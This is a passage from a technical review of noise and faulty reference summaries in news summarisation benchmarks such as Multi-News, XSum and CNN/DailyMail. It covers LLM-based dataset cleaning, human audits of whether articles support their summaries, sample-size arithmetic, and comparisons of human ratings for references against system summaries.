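A vote cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models of different sizes trivia and science questions, and sampled 15 more answers wherever the first was wrong. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of errors they repeated in every sample stayed level or rose slightly. Voting therefore helps stronger models less. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 1,037 law school admission questions, and taking the majority of five answers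 corrected only 18 of its answers. When GPT-5 was wrong, it usually gave the same wrong answer all five times. On the Tyson set, at least three of the five GPT-3.5 runs must have rejected the Associated Press story.

Choi and colleagues suggest replacing the five votes with three from GPT-3.5 and one from the stronger GPT-4o, which would count double. The three GPT-3.5 votes would still be a majority of the five, so they could outvote GPT-4o whenever they shared a mistake. Alternatively, the researchers suggest having GPT-4o review the finished decisions, which would let it overrule even a unanimous vote.

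Using a different model for each vote should also help, but it is unclear by how much. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error in only 9.6% of cases. Studies of models as judges are less encouraging. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that accurate models share more of their errors. A mixed panel is probably still better than five copies of GPT-3.5, but its agreement is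 weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent voters.

### Retraining on the cleaned data

To test whether cleaning had helped, Choi and colleagues trained BART and T5 separately on the original Multi-News and on Multi-News+. They scored all the models on the Multi-News+ test set and averaged the results over three training runs.

| Model and training data | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
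|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, original | 48.64 | 18.86 | 24.11 | 0.640 |
| BART, cleaned | 49.17 | 19.04 | 24.36 | 0.642 |
| T5, original | 40.11 | 13.90 | 21.58 | 0.600 |
| T5, cleaned | 40.45 | 14.17 | 21.84 | 0.603 |

Every score improved, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, but the gains are small. They average about 0.3 points for each model across the three ROUGE measures, less than the half-point difference typical between systems in conference papers. Choi and colleagues do not report how much the scores varied between the three runs.

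Urlana and colleagues' filtering rules, by contrast, lowered both models' scores. This is little evidence of how well the language model finds noise, because the compression rule flags sets for reasons unrelated to noise. A fairer comparison would use only the rules that suit Multi-News, such as those for empty and duplicate documents, and add a search for the most frequent boilerplate. Seventeen of the 24 irrelevant documents in the random sample were system messages, so this search might find most of the noise at almost no cost.

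The tests with Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B give weaker support for cleaning. Noisy prompt examples lowered BERTScore only slightly, and Choi and colleagues do not report how much the scores depend on the choice of examples. Neither model was trained on Multi-News for this test, so the results are relevant to choosing prompt examples but provide little evidence about whether the dataset's scores are valid.

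### The two missing scores

BART and T5 did better on cleaned test articles after training on cleaned articles than after training on the original ones. The experiment tested both versions of each model only on cleaned articles, so it does not measure how much noise has distorted the scores that other researchers published on the original test set. Measuring that would also require testing on the original articles.

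| Trained on | Tested on original articles | Tested on cleaned articles |
|---|---|---|
| Original articles | no score | BART 48.64, T5 40.11 |
| Cleaned articles | no score | BART 49.17, T5 40.45 |

Let S(a, b) be the score of a system trained on version a and tested on version b. Three differences are then of interest:

- S(original, cleaned) − S(original, original) is the amount by which noise in the test articles lowers the score of a system trained in the usual way.
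- S(cleaned, original) − S(original, original) is the benefit of clean training data to a system that will have to deal with noise.
- S(cleaned, cleaned) − S(original, cleaned) is the benefit when the input is clean, which Choi and colleagues measured as 0.53 points for BART and 0.34 for T5.

Running the existing models on the original articles would provide the missing scores without new training. Both tests should use the same 5,584 sets, so that only the articles differ, with separate results for the 38 sets that have no relevant source. Two systems are too few to show whether noise changes rankings, especially as BART leads T5 by more than eight points. With ten or more systems of similar quality, Kendall's tau between the original and cleaned rankings would show how much the rankings depend on the noise.

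Training on cleaned articles could lower a system's scores on the original, uncleaned ones. Giorgi and colleagues continued training PRIMERA on sets of search results in which about four in ten documents did not belong. Its scores improved on search results but fell on the original document sets. Training on clean articles may have the opposite effect, because the system would have no chance to learn to skip irrelevant text such as archive notices.

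Researchers in other fields have separated the effect of cleaning evaluation data from that of cleaning training data. *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits* (2023) reports how cleaning three collections of skin images affected a simple classifier's score. Cleaning only the evaluation images changed the score by +1.2, +0.2 and −4.1 points, while cleaning the training images as well added no more than 0.2. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) likewise reports cases in handwriting recognition in which nearly all of the improvement came from the cleaned evaluation set. If Multi-News behaves like these datasets, Choi and colleagues measured the smaller of the two effects.

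Cleaning can also change the gap between systems. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) re-scores fixed predictions about which meaning a word has in a sentence, using successively better answer keys. The last round of corrections raised the language models' scores by 1.7 to 3.8 points and those of older, specially trained systems by 0.3 to 0.7. Those corrections changed the answers, whereas Multi-News+ changes only the input, so these figures can't be applied to it. But because cleaning can affect systems differently, testing one or two is not enough.

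*Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) warns that cleaning a benchmark with a language model may bias the benchmark towards similar models, which is another reason to test many systems. In Multi-News+, a summariser that judges relevance much as GPT-3.5 does could have an advantage, because GPT-3.5 has already removed the articles that both would treat as irrelevant but an editor would keep.

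### How large the distortion could be

The distortion from the 38 test sets without a relevant source has an upper limit. If a system would otherwise average 49 on ROUGE-1 but scores zero on these sets, its average over all 5,622 test sets falls by 49 × 38 ÷ 5,622, or 0.33 points. The true drop must be smaller, since any two news texts share common words. When Giorgi and colleagues scored a digest from a different set, matched for length, it still got about 42% of the best system's score, averaged over the three ROUGE measures. At that rate the drop would be about 0.2 points. It would also be similar for all systems, so these sets alone are unlikely to change a ranking.

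The sets that lost only some of their articles are harder to judge. In Giorgi and colleagues' mildest search experiment, each summariser received as many search results as the set had original documents. A quarter of the results did not belong, and a quarter of the originals were missing. The average ROUGE score fell by 1.61 points for PRIMERA, 1.15 for PEGASUS, 0.80 for LSG-BART and 0.47 for GPT-3.5. Ordinary noise in Multi-News should lower scores less, since it usually appears alongside the real articles instead of replacing them, and most of it is boilerplate rather than other news. It seems plausible that this noise distorts scores by up to about a point, and if the distortion differed by a few tenths between systems, that would be enough to reorder close competitors. Confirming this would require the missing scores.

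### A filter that reads the answer

GPT-3.5 selected which articles to keep by comparing them with the digest. A summariser in use has no digest, because its task is to write one. A cleaned test set therefore gives it help it would not have in practice. In the Paltrow set, for example, a system that receives both articles has to work out whether the story is about Martin or Pitt. If the filter removes the radio interview because the digest is mostly about Martin, the system no longer has to make that choice.

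This matters less for boilerplate, which anyone can recognise without the digest. A reasonable compromise would be to remove cookie messages, archive notices and empty pages from the test set, and to keep real news articles even if the editor made little use of them. Multi-News+ does not separate the two kinds of deletion, although the model's written reasoning should make them fairly easy to sort.

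Some filters work without the reference summary. *PreSumm* (Koniaev, Ernst and Cheung, 2025) trained a model to predict from an article alone how well summarisation systems would do on it, then moved the lowest-scoring articles in each Multi-News set to the end, where the input limit would cut them off first. With a limit of 256 tokens, this raised BART's ROUGE-1 score from 33.51 to 34.03, about as much as Choi and colleagues gained by retraining. With 1,024 tokens, the gain was 0.30 and not statistically significant. The filter has its own bias, because it gives low scores to articles that are complex or change subject as well as to badly crawled ones. *A Unified Retrieval Framework with Document Ranking and EDU Filtering* (2025) similarly ranks the documents by predicted relevance and cuts the least important passages to fit the input limit. A working system could use such a filter, and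 its effect on scores would then count as part of that system's performance.

### Whether noisy input is realistic

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may have to summarise unfiltered documents from a crawler, and that a model trained on the original Multi-News might suit that job better. They recommend the original for systems that will receive noisy, unfiltered documents, and Multi-News+ for systems that will receive clean ones.

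This is sensible advice on training, and it fits what Giorgi and colleagues found when they trained on search results. It is a weaker defence of the original test set. Cookie messages and paywalls also appear in live crawls, but Multi-News contains descriptions of the Wayback Machine's crawls because of how Fabbri and colleagues collected the pages. A system that reads live news sites would rarely encounter these descriptions, so learning to ignore them is of little use outside this benchmark.

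The sets with no relevant source are even harder to defend. Given five copies of Politwoops' description of itself, a good system should report that the documents contain no news, or summarise the description. Either answer would probably score poorly on ROUGE against the digest, which is mostly about specific tweets that politicians had deleted. A system that invented plausible tweets by politicians might well score higher.

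A test of robustness to noise needs to measure robustness separately from summarising skill. Scores on the original Multi-News combine the two, because its source articles contain an unknown amount of noise. *MUDDLE*, a test of how well models find information in documents, adds irrelevant documents as a separate condition and distinguishes those on a related topic from random ones. Researchers could do the same with Multi-News by adding known amounts of boilerplate or unrelated news to a checked clean set, then reporting the clean score and the loss from each kind of noise separately.

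### Cleaning since Multi-News+

Researchers still use the original dataset. *BLooP* (2026), which tests a way of guiding language models to copy word pairs from the source, reports scores on all 5,622 original test sets, as does *Attributable by Construction*. *Diagnosing LLM Reranker Behavior Under Fixed Evidence Pools* (2026), which compares programs that rank documents by relevance, uses 345 large Multi-News sets on the grounds that an editor had judged the sources in each relevant to a single topic. The editor chose the links, but the crawler did not always save the linked pages. Using the original dataset is reasonable because it keeps new scores comparable with old ones, but it also keeps the noise.

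Newer cleaning methods mostly use models to select items for people to check. In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a language model directed annotators to the items most likely to be wrong in two collections of sentences translated into formal logic. About 42% of the items contained errors, and correcting them raised the accuracy of current models by 11 to 23 points. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) looks for questions that stronger models get wrong more often than weaker ones, which suggests that the stored answer may be wrong. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

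The same division of labour would suit Multi-News. Choi and colleagues proposed screening the dataset first and running the full procedure only on documents that looked suspicious, mainly to save money. But $550 is already cheap, and people's attention is scarcer. The model removed 2,802 articles from the test set. At a minute each, one person could read them all in under 50 hours, restore the ones like the Tyson story, and mark which of the others are boilerplate and which are real news.

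## Checking by hand whether reference summaries are supported by their articles

A source article can be free of noise and still not support its reference summary. Programs can search a whole dataset for unsupported summaries, but people first have to read a sample to establish what the programs should find.

### How facts go missing from the article

The opening sentence that XSum's creators removed was often the only one that gave a person's full name or the place of an event. One article begins "Archibald, 22, dominated the event" and never identifies the event. Its reference summary, which Guo and colleagues print, says that "british olympic champion katie archibald" won the omnium in Paris, a day after another victory at the same European Track Championships. Six of the summary's 21 words are neither in the article nor inferable from it: Katie, omnium, European, track, championships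 and Paris. The article supports the rest, since it mentions her Olympic gold medal in Rio and the title she won 24 hours earlier.

Hasan, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern in *XL-Sum*, a newer BBC dataset that covers 44 languages and uses each story's bold introductory paragraph as the reference summary. More than 75% of the summaries with extra information contained first names, job titles or spelled-out acronyms that the article lacked. One summary had "President-elect Joe Biden", although the article never gave his first name. The problem is worse in very short articles. In *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries*, Gilhuly and Shahzad (2025) spot-checked English XL-Sum articles of under 100 words, mostly routine police reports and photo stories, and very often found facts that were only in the summary. They suggest that readers may prefer this in a short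 text because it avoids repetition.

CNN/DailyMail has a different problem, because some of its highlights are teasers. One article reports that the reality television star Emily Maynard plans to move to Hollywood and marry on air, but its complete reference summary is "Bachelorette spoiler alert". This summary contains nothing false or unsupported, but it leaves out everything in the story. Other highlights point to other pages, such as one about the footballer Didier Drogba that ends with "CLICK HERE for all the latest Chelsea news", which no system could or should reproduce.

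### An audit of 600 pairs

Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, measured how common these faults are using 200 pairs each from CNN/DailyMail, XSum and Gigaword. Gigaword is an older dataset in which a system is given about 30 words from a news story and must generate its headline.

They defined six classes in order of priority, three for faulty pairs and three for sound pairs of increasing difficulty:

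| Class | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Incomplete or irrelevant | The summary breaks off or has nothing to do with the article |
| Entity missing | The summary contains a name, date or event that the article lacks |
| Evidence missing | The article has all the entities but lacks an idea on which the summary relies |
| Extractive | The summary copies the article's words, mostly in order, with small changes |
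| Paraphrase | The summary replaces or reorders most of the words but needs no reasoning |
| Inference | The writer had to draw a conclusion or work out what a phrase refers to |

An annotator goes down the list and assigns the first class that fits, so a paraphrase with an unsupported name counts as Entity missing.

Two of the researchers independently labelled every pair. They chose the same class for 70% of the Gigaword pairs, 68% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs and 73% of the XSum pairs. All the researchers then discussed each disagreement until they settled on a label.

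| Dataset | Faulty | Extractive | Paraphrase or Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword | 44.5% | 24.5% | 31% |
| XSum | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| CNN/DailyMail | 18% | 18% | 64% |

The XSum figure falls to 54% without two incomplete summaries, which Tejaswin and colleagues left out of their later analysis. Gigaword has the most extreme faults. Almost 14% of its sample was incomplete or irrelevant. For example, the reference summary for a report of an American rugby victory over Uruguay is "London testing, please ignore." Another reference is "US takes the credit for Israel-Hezbollah ceasefire by Carole Landry", although the source text doesn't name Hezbollah or include the reporter's byline.

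Initial agreement was about 70%, but this counts two annotators as disagreeing when one chooses Paraphrase and the other Inference, even though both labels mean that the pair is sound. Tejaswin and colleagues do not report how often annotators disagreed about whether a pair was faulty, which an auditor needs to know. They say that they should have used two labels, one for quality and one for difficulty, since most XSum pairs with a missing entity would also have fitted Paraphrase or Inference.

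A sound label here means only that the article supports the summary. The reference about Drogba counts as Inference despite its invitation to click, and so does the Gigaword headline "ON NOT WASTING WASTE". The shares in the table therefore undercount references that are poor summaries for other reasons.

### Scores and metric agreement by class

Tejaswin and colleagues next scored the output of 27 systems (seven on Gigaword, 11 on CNN/DailyMail and nine on XSum) and averaged the scores for each class. On Gigaword, systems scored lowest on every metric against the incomplete and irrelevant references. Among the sound pairs in Gigaword and CNN/DailyMail, systems scored highest on Extractive references, lower on Paraphrase and lowest on Inference.

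But on CNN/DailyMail and XSum, references with missing entities or evidence gave scores similar to those for Paraphrase. Tejaswin and colleagues attribute this to length. The average reference has 8 words in Gigaword, 21 in XSum and 54 in CNN/DailyMail, so one or two missing facts make up a much smaller part of a CNN/DailyMail reference.

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose that a system reproduces a reference of n words perfectly, except that it leaves out k words it cannot know. Its ROUGE-1 precision is 1 and its recall is (n − k) ÷ n, so its F1 is

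2(n − k) ÷ (2n − k)

The table gives the highest possible scores when the system has to omit a two-word name from the middle of the reference.

| Reference length | Best ROUGE-1 | Best ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 words (Gigaword) | 85.7 | 66.7 |
| 21 words (XSum) | 95.0 | 89.5 |
| 54 words (CNN/DailyMail) | 98.1 | 96.2 |

ROUGE-2 falls further because removing two adjacent words breaks three word pairs. Real systems usually lose less than this because they would have missed many of the words anyway. Similar scores for faulty and sound references are therefore poor evidence that the faults are harmless, since faults in a long text may barely change the ROUGE score.

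Tejaswin and colleagues also tested whether metrics agree. For each article, they correlated two metrics' scores across all systems, then averaged the correlations. On Gigaword, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and MoverScore, which compares the meanings of words, was 0.68 overall and 0.82 on Extractive references. On CNN/DailyMail, the correlation between ROUGE-1 and BERTScore was 0.85 on Extractive references and about 0.72 on Paraphrase and Inference references.

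The metrics also agreed best with human scores on Extractive references. Those scores came from the pyramid method, in which people list the facts in a reference summary and count how many a system's summary conveys. They covered only 100 CNN/DailyMail articles, of which perhaps 18 had Extractive references, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The pyramid method also treats the reference summary as true, so it penalises a faithful summary for omitting an unsupported fact that the reference contains, just as ROUGE does.

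### Unsupported words in XSum

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, looked at XSum in more detail. They chose 500 test articles at random and took five summaries of each, the reference and four from neural systems. Three annotators, all fluent in English and practised from two pilot studies, read each summary and marked every span of words that the article did not support. They were told to ignore the summary's general quality.

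They also labelled each span as extrinsic if it added something absent from the article, or intrinsic if it misrepresented something in the article. Even a journalist's accurate sentence can contain an intrinsic span. For instance, a summary might contain "President Obama" when the article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them.

Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as unfaithful if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common. By this rule, 76.9% of the reference summaries were unfaithful. Extrinsic content appeared in 73.1% of the references and intrinsic content in 7.4%. The systems' summaries had intrinsic content more often, in 17% to 20% of cases. The annotators agreed well on the references, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

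Based on the published totals, an annotator marked an average of 8.6 words per reference as extrinsic, more than a third of a typical XSum reference. Some of those words presumably occur in the article, because people tend to mark whole phrases, but the faults clearly go beyond missing first names.

Unsupported content can still be true, so Maynez and colleagues ran a second round in which annotators checked summaries against Wikipedia and Google. For each system, all three annotators confirmed as true only 3% to 11% of the summaries with unsupported content. They left the references out of this round because they were "presumably factual". Their conclusion that over 90% of extrinsic content was erroneous therefore applies to neural systems from 2020 and earlier, not to the BBC's opening sentences, which served as the references.

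### Why the audits disagree

Maynez and colleagues found faults in 76.9% of XSum references, and Tejaswin and colleagues found them in 54%, or 55% if incomplete references are counted. Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of more than 20 points between samples of 500 and 200 references. The two groups most likely used different criteria. Maynez and colleagues' annotators could mark a single word as unsupported, while Tejaswin and colleagues looked for entities or ideas missing from the article and allowed the writer some inference.

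One XSum reference says that Hyundai will defer payments from US federal employees affected by "the partial government shutdown". The article describes a shutdown but never calls it partial. Tejaswin and colleagues labelled this pair a Paraphrase, meaning they considered it sound. An annotator looking for unsupported words could reasonably have marked "partial".

Hasan and colleagues ran a third audit with professional annotators, who read about 250 article-summary pairs per dataset. If a summary conveyed what the article was about, the annotators judged whether it contained anything a reader could not infer from the article. A pair counted as having extra information if either of two annotators said yes.

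| Audit | What counted as a fault | Who had to agree | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tejaswin and colleagues | Missing entity or evidence, or an incomplete or irrelevant summary | Everyone, after discussion | 18% | 55% |
| Hasan and colleagues | Any information that the article does not imply | Either of two annotators | 25% | 72% |
| Maynez and colleagues | Any unsupported word | All three annotators | not tested | 76.9% |

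Counting a pair as unsupported when either annotator objects produces a higher rate than requiring both to object. Maynez and colleagues found the highest rate even though they required three people to agree, which suggests that the size of the unit being judged mattered more than the voting rule. On CNN/DailyMail, the seven-point difference between the two audits could be due to chance.

All three audits found far more faults in XSum than any audit found in CNN/DailyMail. Hasan and colleagues also had annotators check whether the summaries contradicted their articles, which they did in 1.2% of the CNN/DailyMail pairs and none of the XSum pairs. Almost all the unsupported content in these references adds information to the article rather than contradicting it.

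### How many pairs to read

The 18% rate for CNN/DailyMail means 36 faulty pairs in a sample of 200. For a random sample, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the rate and n is the number of pairs. With p = 0.18 and n = 200, the margin is 5.3 points, so the true rate probably lies between 12.7% and 23.3%. In a test set of 11,490 pairs, that is anywhere from about 1,460 to 2,680 faulty references.

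Solving the same formula for n gives the sample needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

| Margin of error | Pairs needed if the rate is about 18% | Pairs needed if the rate is about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 227 | 385 |
| ±3 points | 631 | 1,068 |
| ±2 points | 1,418 | 2,401 |
| ±1 point | 5,671 | 9,604 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many pairs. An auditor who can't estimate the rate should use the 50% column, which gives the largest sample for any margin. Fewer pairs are needed when the sample is a large part of the dataset. For a margin of one point on the CNN/DailyMail test set, about 3,800 pairs would be enough, instead of 5,671.

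For most purposes, 200 to 400 pairs are enough. A sample of that size easily shows that XSum has a more serious problem than CNN/DailyMail, but it is too small for finer comparisons, such as checking whether cleaning has lowered the rate from 18% to 13%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, an auditor would have to read about 820 pairs from each version. Estimating separate rates for parts of a dataset also requires more pairs. CNN supplied about 30% of the articles in CNN/DailyMail, so a random sample of 200 contains about 60 of them, and the margin of error for CNN alone is nearly ten percentage points.

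Small samples can miss rare faults. If an auditor finds no cases in n pairs, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Tejaswin and colleagues found no incomplete or irrelevant summaries among their 200 CNN/DailyMail pairs, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 170 pairs in the test set. The dataset does contain references that are useless as summaries, such as "Bachelorette spoiler alert", which Guo and colleagues found among the pairs that their automatic checks had scored lowest.

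These margins don't account for annotators' mistakes. If 18% of references are faulty, and annotators miss 10% of the faulty ones and wrongly reject 5% of the sound ones, they would report a rate of 20.3%. Reading more pairs would not bring that figure closer to 18%.

### What to ask annotators

Clear instructions can reduce such mistakes. The hardest part is deciding how much a reader may infer. One XL-Sum reference reports that 30 jobs are at risk at two First Milk creameries in Pembrokeshire and the Lake District. The article mentions 10 posts in Haverfordwest and 20 at a plant in Aspatria, Cumbria. A reader can add 10 and 20, but has to know that Haverfordwest is in Pembrokeshire, and nothing in the article identifies First Milk. Annotators need a rule for each of these cases before they start.

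People who follow the news may also overlook a missing fact because they already know it. *Attributable by Construction*, which tests whether cited passages support claims in Multi-News summaries, addresses this by instructing annotators on every screen to judge whether the displayed text alone establishes the claim and to disregard their own knowledge. Each annotator first completed 20 practice items with feedback, which did not count towards the results.

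Longer summaries should be checked sentence by sentence. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, first had people rate whole summaries of CNN/DailyMail and XSum articles on a scale, but agreement was lower than for single sentences and the ratings did not show where the errors were. Pagnoni and colleagues then showed crowdworkers each sentence within its summary. The crowdworkers decided whether the article supported the sentence and, if not, chose the type of error. To qualify, they had to score over 85% on a test, and the researchers kept testing them with planted errors.

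Three workers judged each of 4,942 sentences from system summaries, with a kappa of 0.58 on whether the article supported the sentence. When all three judged a sentence unsupported, their kappa on the type of error was only 0.39. On a sample of 201 judgements, the majority's decision matched an expert's with a kappa of 0.86. The same procedure would work for reference summaries, but the lower agreement on error types suggests that an audit's overall error rate is more reliable than its breakdown by type.

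*Averaging Bias* (2026) reports that summaries people have labelled faithful can contain unsupported sentences, which is a further reason to avoid whole-summary labels. In its check of 100 summaries from four benchmarks, an annotator labelled all 492 sentences without seeing the benchmark's label or any model's verdict. An audit of CNN/DailyMail references, which have several sentences each, could undercount faults if annotators gave only one verdict per summary.

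### Audits with language models

The largest recent audit of news reference summaries used GPT-3.5 instead of human readers. Gilhuly and Shahzad tested 6,370 article-summary pairs from the English XL-Sum test set, with articles of 100 to 400 words. GPT-3.5 listed the separate facts in each summary, then judged whether the article supported each one. On average, it judged 68.6% of the facts in a reference summary to be supported, compared with 85% to 90% in summaries generated by seven systems.

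To measure the model's own errors, Gilhuly and Shahzad had GPT-3.5 check each fact against the summary from which it had extracted that fact. A perfect checker would accept all of them, but GPT-3.5 accepted 93.9% for the reference summaries. TextRank, a program that only copies sentences from the article, provides another control. Its summaries should score 100%, but they scored 87.9%. The model evidently rejects many supported facts, so the 19-point gap between the reference summaries and the copied sentences is a better guide to how well the references are supported than their score of 68.6%.

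The checker found support for 85.6% of the facts in news summaries that people had written specially for another benchmark, about the same as for the systems' summaries. This suggests that it did not simply score human writing lower. The content filter on the GPT-3.5 service blocked some articles, mostly about violent crime, so an audit that drops them underrepresents such news.

Models can also help people choose what to read. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) describes a procedure in which several models relabel a dataset and experts review the items flagged as suspicious. This finds faults quickly, but the fault rate among flagged items is not the rate for the whole dataset. To estimate that rate, an auditor also has to read a random sample of the unflagged pairs and weight each group's fault rate by its size.

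Suppose a model flags 30% of pairs and an auditor reads 100 flagged and 100 unflagged pairs. If 50% of the flagged pairs and 4% of the unflagged ones are faulty, the overall rate is 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 4% = 17.8%. The margin of error is 4.0 points, compared with 5.3 for a simple random sample of 200. The auditor also sees about 50 faulty pairs instead of 36.

### True facts that the article lacks

Many unsupported facts in references are true, and readers may well want them. Maynez and colleagues argue that a summary may include background knowledge if it is true and improves the summary, as when a sports report reflects an understanding of the game. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of the unsupported content in system summaries was true and could provide useful background. Their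 result looks more favourable than Maynez and colleagues' 3% to 11%, partly because Cao, Dong and Cheung judged individual names and other entities, while Maynez and colleagues required the whole summary to be true.

Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, that checking summaries only against the source is unfair to people, because people more often add context deliberately, while models more often invent it. They compared human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other models on five datasets. When they checked facts against the source alone, the human references scored below the models' average on one dataset, SciNews, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. The references' score recovered when Liu and colleagues checked against outside evidence.

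This is a good argument against calling every unsupported fact an error, but such facts are still unsuitable as test answers. A system that receives only the Archibald article cannot learn from it that the race took place in Paris. It can leave out the city and score slightly lower on ROUGE, or it can guess. A large model may remember the event from its training data, but then the score partly measures memory, which will not help the model summarise news about events after its training. Hasan and colleagues suggest that such outside knowledge may explain why pretrained models do so well on these datasets.

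Training on such references may do more harm than scoring against them. Gilhuly and Shahzad ask whether the references act as "impossible examples" that teach a model to make things up, though they are less concerned about this now that fewer people train models specifically for summarisation.

An audit can accommodate both views by recording separately whether the article supports each addition and whether the addition is true. False additions should be removed from the reference. True ones can stay if every system also receives the text that contains them. For XSum, this could just mean supplying the headline or the date and place of the report. Otherwise, the scorer should ignore those words so that systems are not penalised for omitting them.

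## Asking readers to rate reference summaries against system summaries

An audit that checks whether the article supports the reference summary would pass one as useless as "Bachelorette spoiler alert". To measure quality, researchers ask people to rate the reference alongside several systems' summaries of the same article, unlabelled and in shuffled order. They then compare the average rating for each source. Good references should rank at or near the top. If ordinary systems rank above them, a system can raise its ROUGE score by becoming more like summaries that readers rate lower.

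### CNN/DailyMail highlights against Lead-3

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI's language models on people's choices between pairs of summaries. They worked mainly with Reddit posts but also tested their models on CNN/DailyMail. They hired and trained labellers, who scored each news summary from 1 to 7 for coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. They told the labellers to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences ran, because the references had started out as bullet points.

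| Summary | Mean length (characters) | Overall quality | Gain per 100 extra characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |
| T5, trained on the references | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| Reference | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| OpenAI model trained on the references | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |

The labellers rated Lead-3 0.69 points higher than the references, partly because its summaries are about 50% longer and so cover more. To correct for length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a line predicting a summary's quality from its length and used it to estimate Lead-3's score at the references' average length. The correction is 1.61 × 0.34 = 0.55 points, which lowers Lead-3's score to 5.68, still slightly above the references.

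Another way to correct for length is to estimate how longer references would score. Among the references, scores rise by 0.14 points per 100 characters, so references of 475 characters would score 5.77, still 0.46 points below Lead-3. Length explains between a third and four fifths of the gap, depending on the direction of the correction. T5's summaries need no correction because they are almost exactly as long as the references, and they scored 0.38 points higher.

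Stiennon and colleagues suspected a labelling error and checked a sample of 143 comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, the labeller had scored Lead-3 at least three points above the reference. Two faults in the references explained most of these gaps. Thirteen of the 20 references omitted one of the article's key points, and ten added information that the article did not contain, so at least three did both. The omissions occurred because editors often write highlights for someone who has just read the headline, which the dataset does not include.

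Leaving out the 20 cases would raise the references' score by about half a point relative to Lead-3. This somewhat overstates the effect of the two faults, because leaving out only the cases where the references lost most heavily would narrow the gap whatever the cause, and the references won by a similar margin in seven others. But Stiennon and colleagues thought the labellers' explanations made sense, and concluded that using the highlights as reference summaries was "potentially problematic".

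### Which qualities the highlights lack

An overall score doesn't show what the raters disliked. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked three people who had written about summarisation research to rate 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail test articles, along with the reference summaries. The raters separately scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (whether the article supports the summary), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and relevance (whether the summary selects the important content).

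| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 3.26 | 4.47 | 4.79 | 3.77 |
| Lead-3 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| See and colleagues' network | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| T5 | 4.00 | 4.93 | 4.93 | 4.23 |
| BART | 4.18 | 4.94 | 4.90 | 4.25 |

The references score lower than Lead-3 on all four criteria, with the largest gap on coherence. One of them starts "the incident occurred on april 7 north of poland in the baltic sea" and never identifies the incident. The next two bullets give the American and Russian accounts of where a plane was flying. The experts gave this reference 2.0 for coherence and 2.3 for relevance.

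On CNN's website, the same bullets appear beside a headline and a story, and a visitor would have no trouble understanding them. A low coherence rating is therefore weak evidence that the editors wrote them badly. It mostly reflects how researchers later joined the bullets into a paragraph and removed them from the page. Showing raters the headline would help distinguish poor writing from missing context, because a reference that then became clear would only have lacked context.

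Coherence also matters less than the other criteria for the benchmark's scores. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 are barely affected by sentence order, so a disjointed list of the right facts could still work as a reference. The gaps in consistency and relevance are more damaging because they mean the reference contains the wrong facts. SummEval's experts lowered both ratings when a reference included links or teasers for other stories.

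Ratings depend heavily on who gives them. Five crowdworkers rated each of the same summaries, and their average scores had close to zero correlation with the experts'. The crowdworkers gave the summary about the incident 4.0 for coherence, twice the experts' score. The experts gave full marks on every criterion to a well-written summary about a Buckingham Palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover, but the crowdworkers gave it between 3.4 and 3.8. The crowdworkers' scores also varied little across criteria, perhaps because they applied one general impression to all four.

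The experts did not agree easily either. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement on the same scale as kappa, was 0.41 for their first round of ratings. It rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they could see one another's scores and reconsider the ones that differed most. Some of the improvement came from correcting mistakes, but some may have come from experts moving towards the majority.

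### References against large language models

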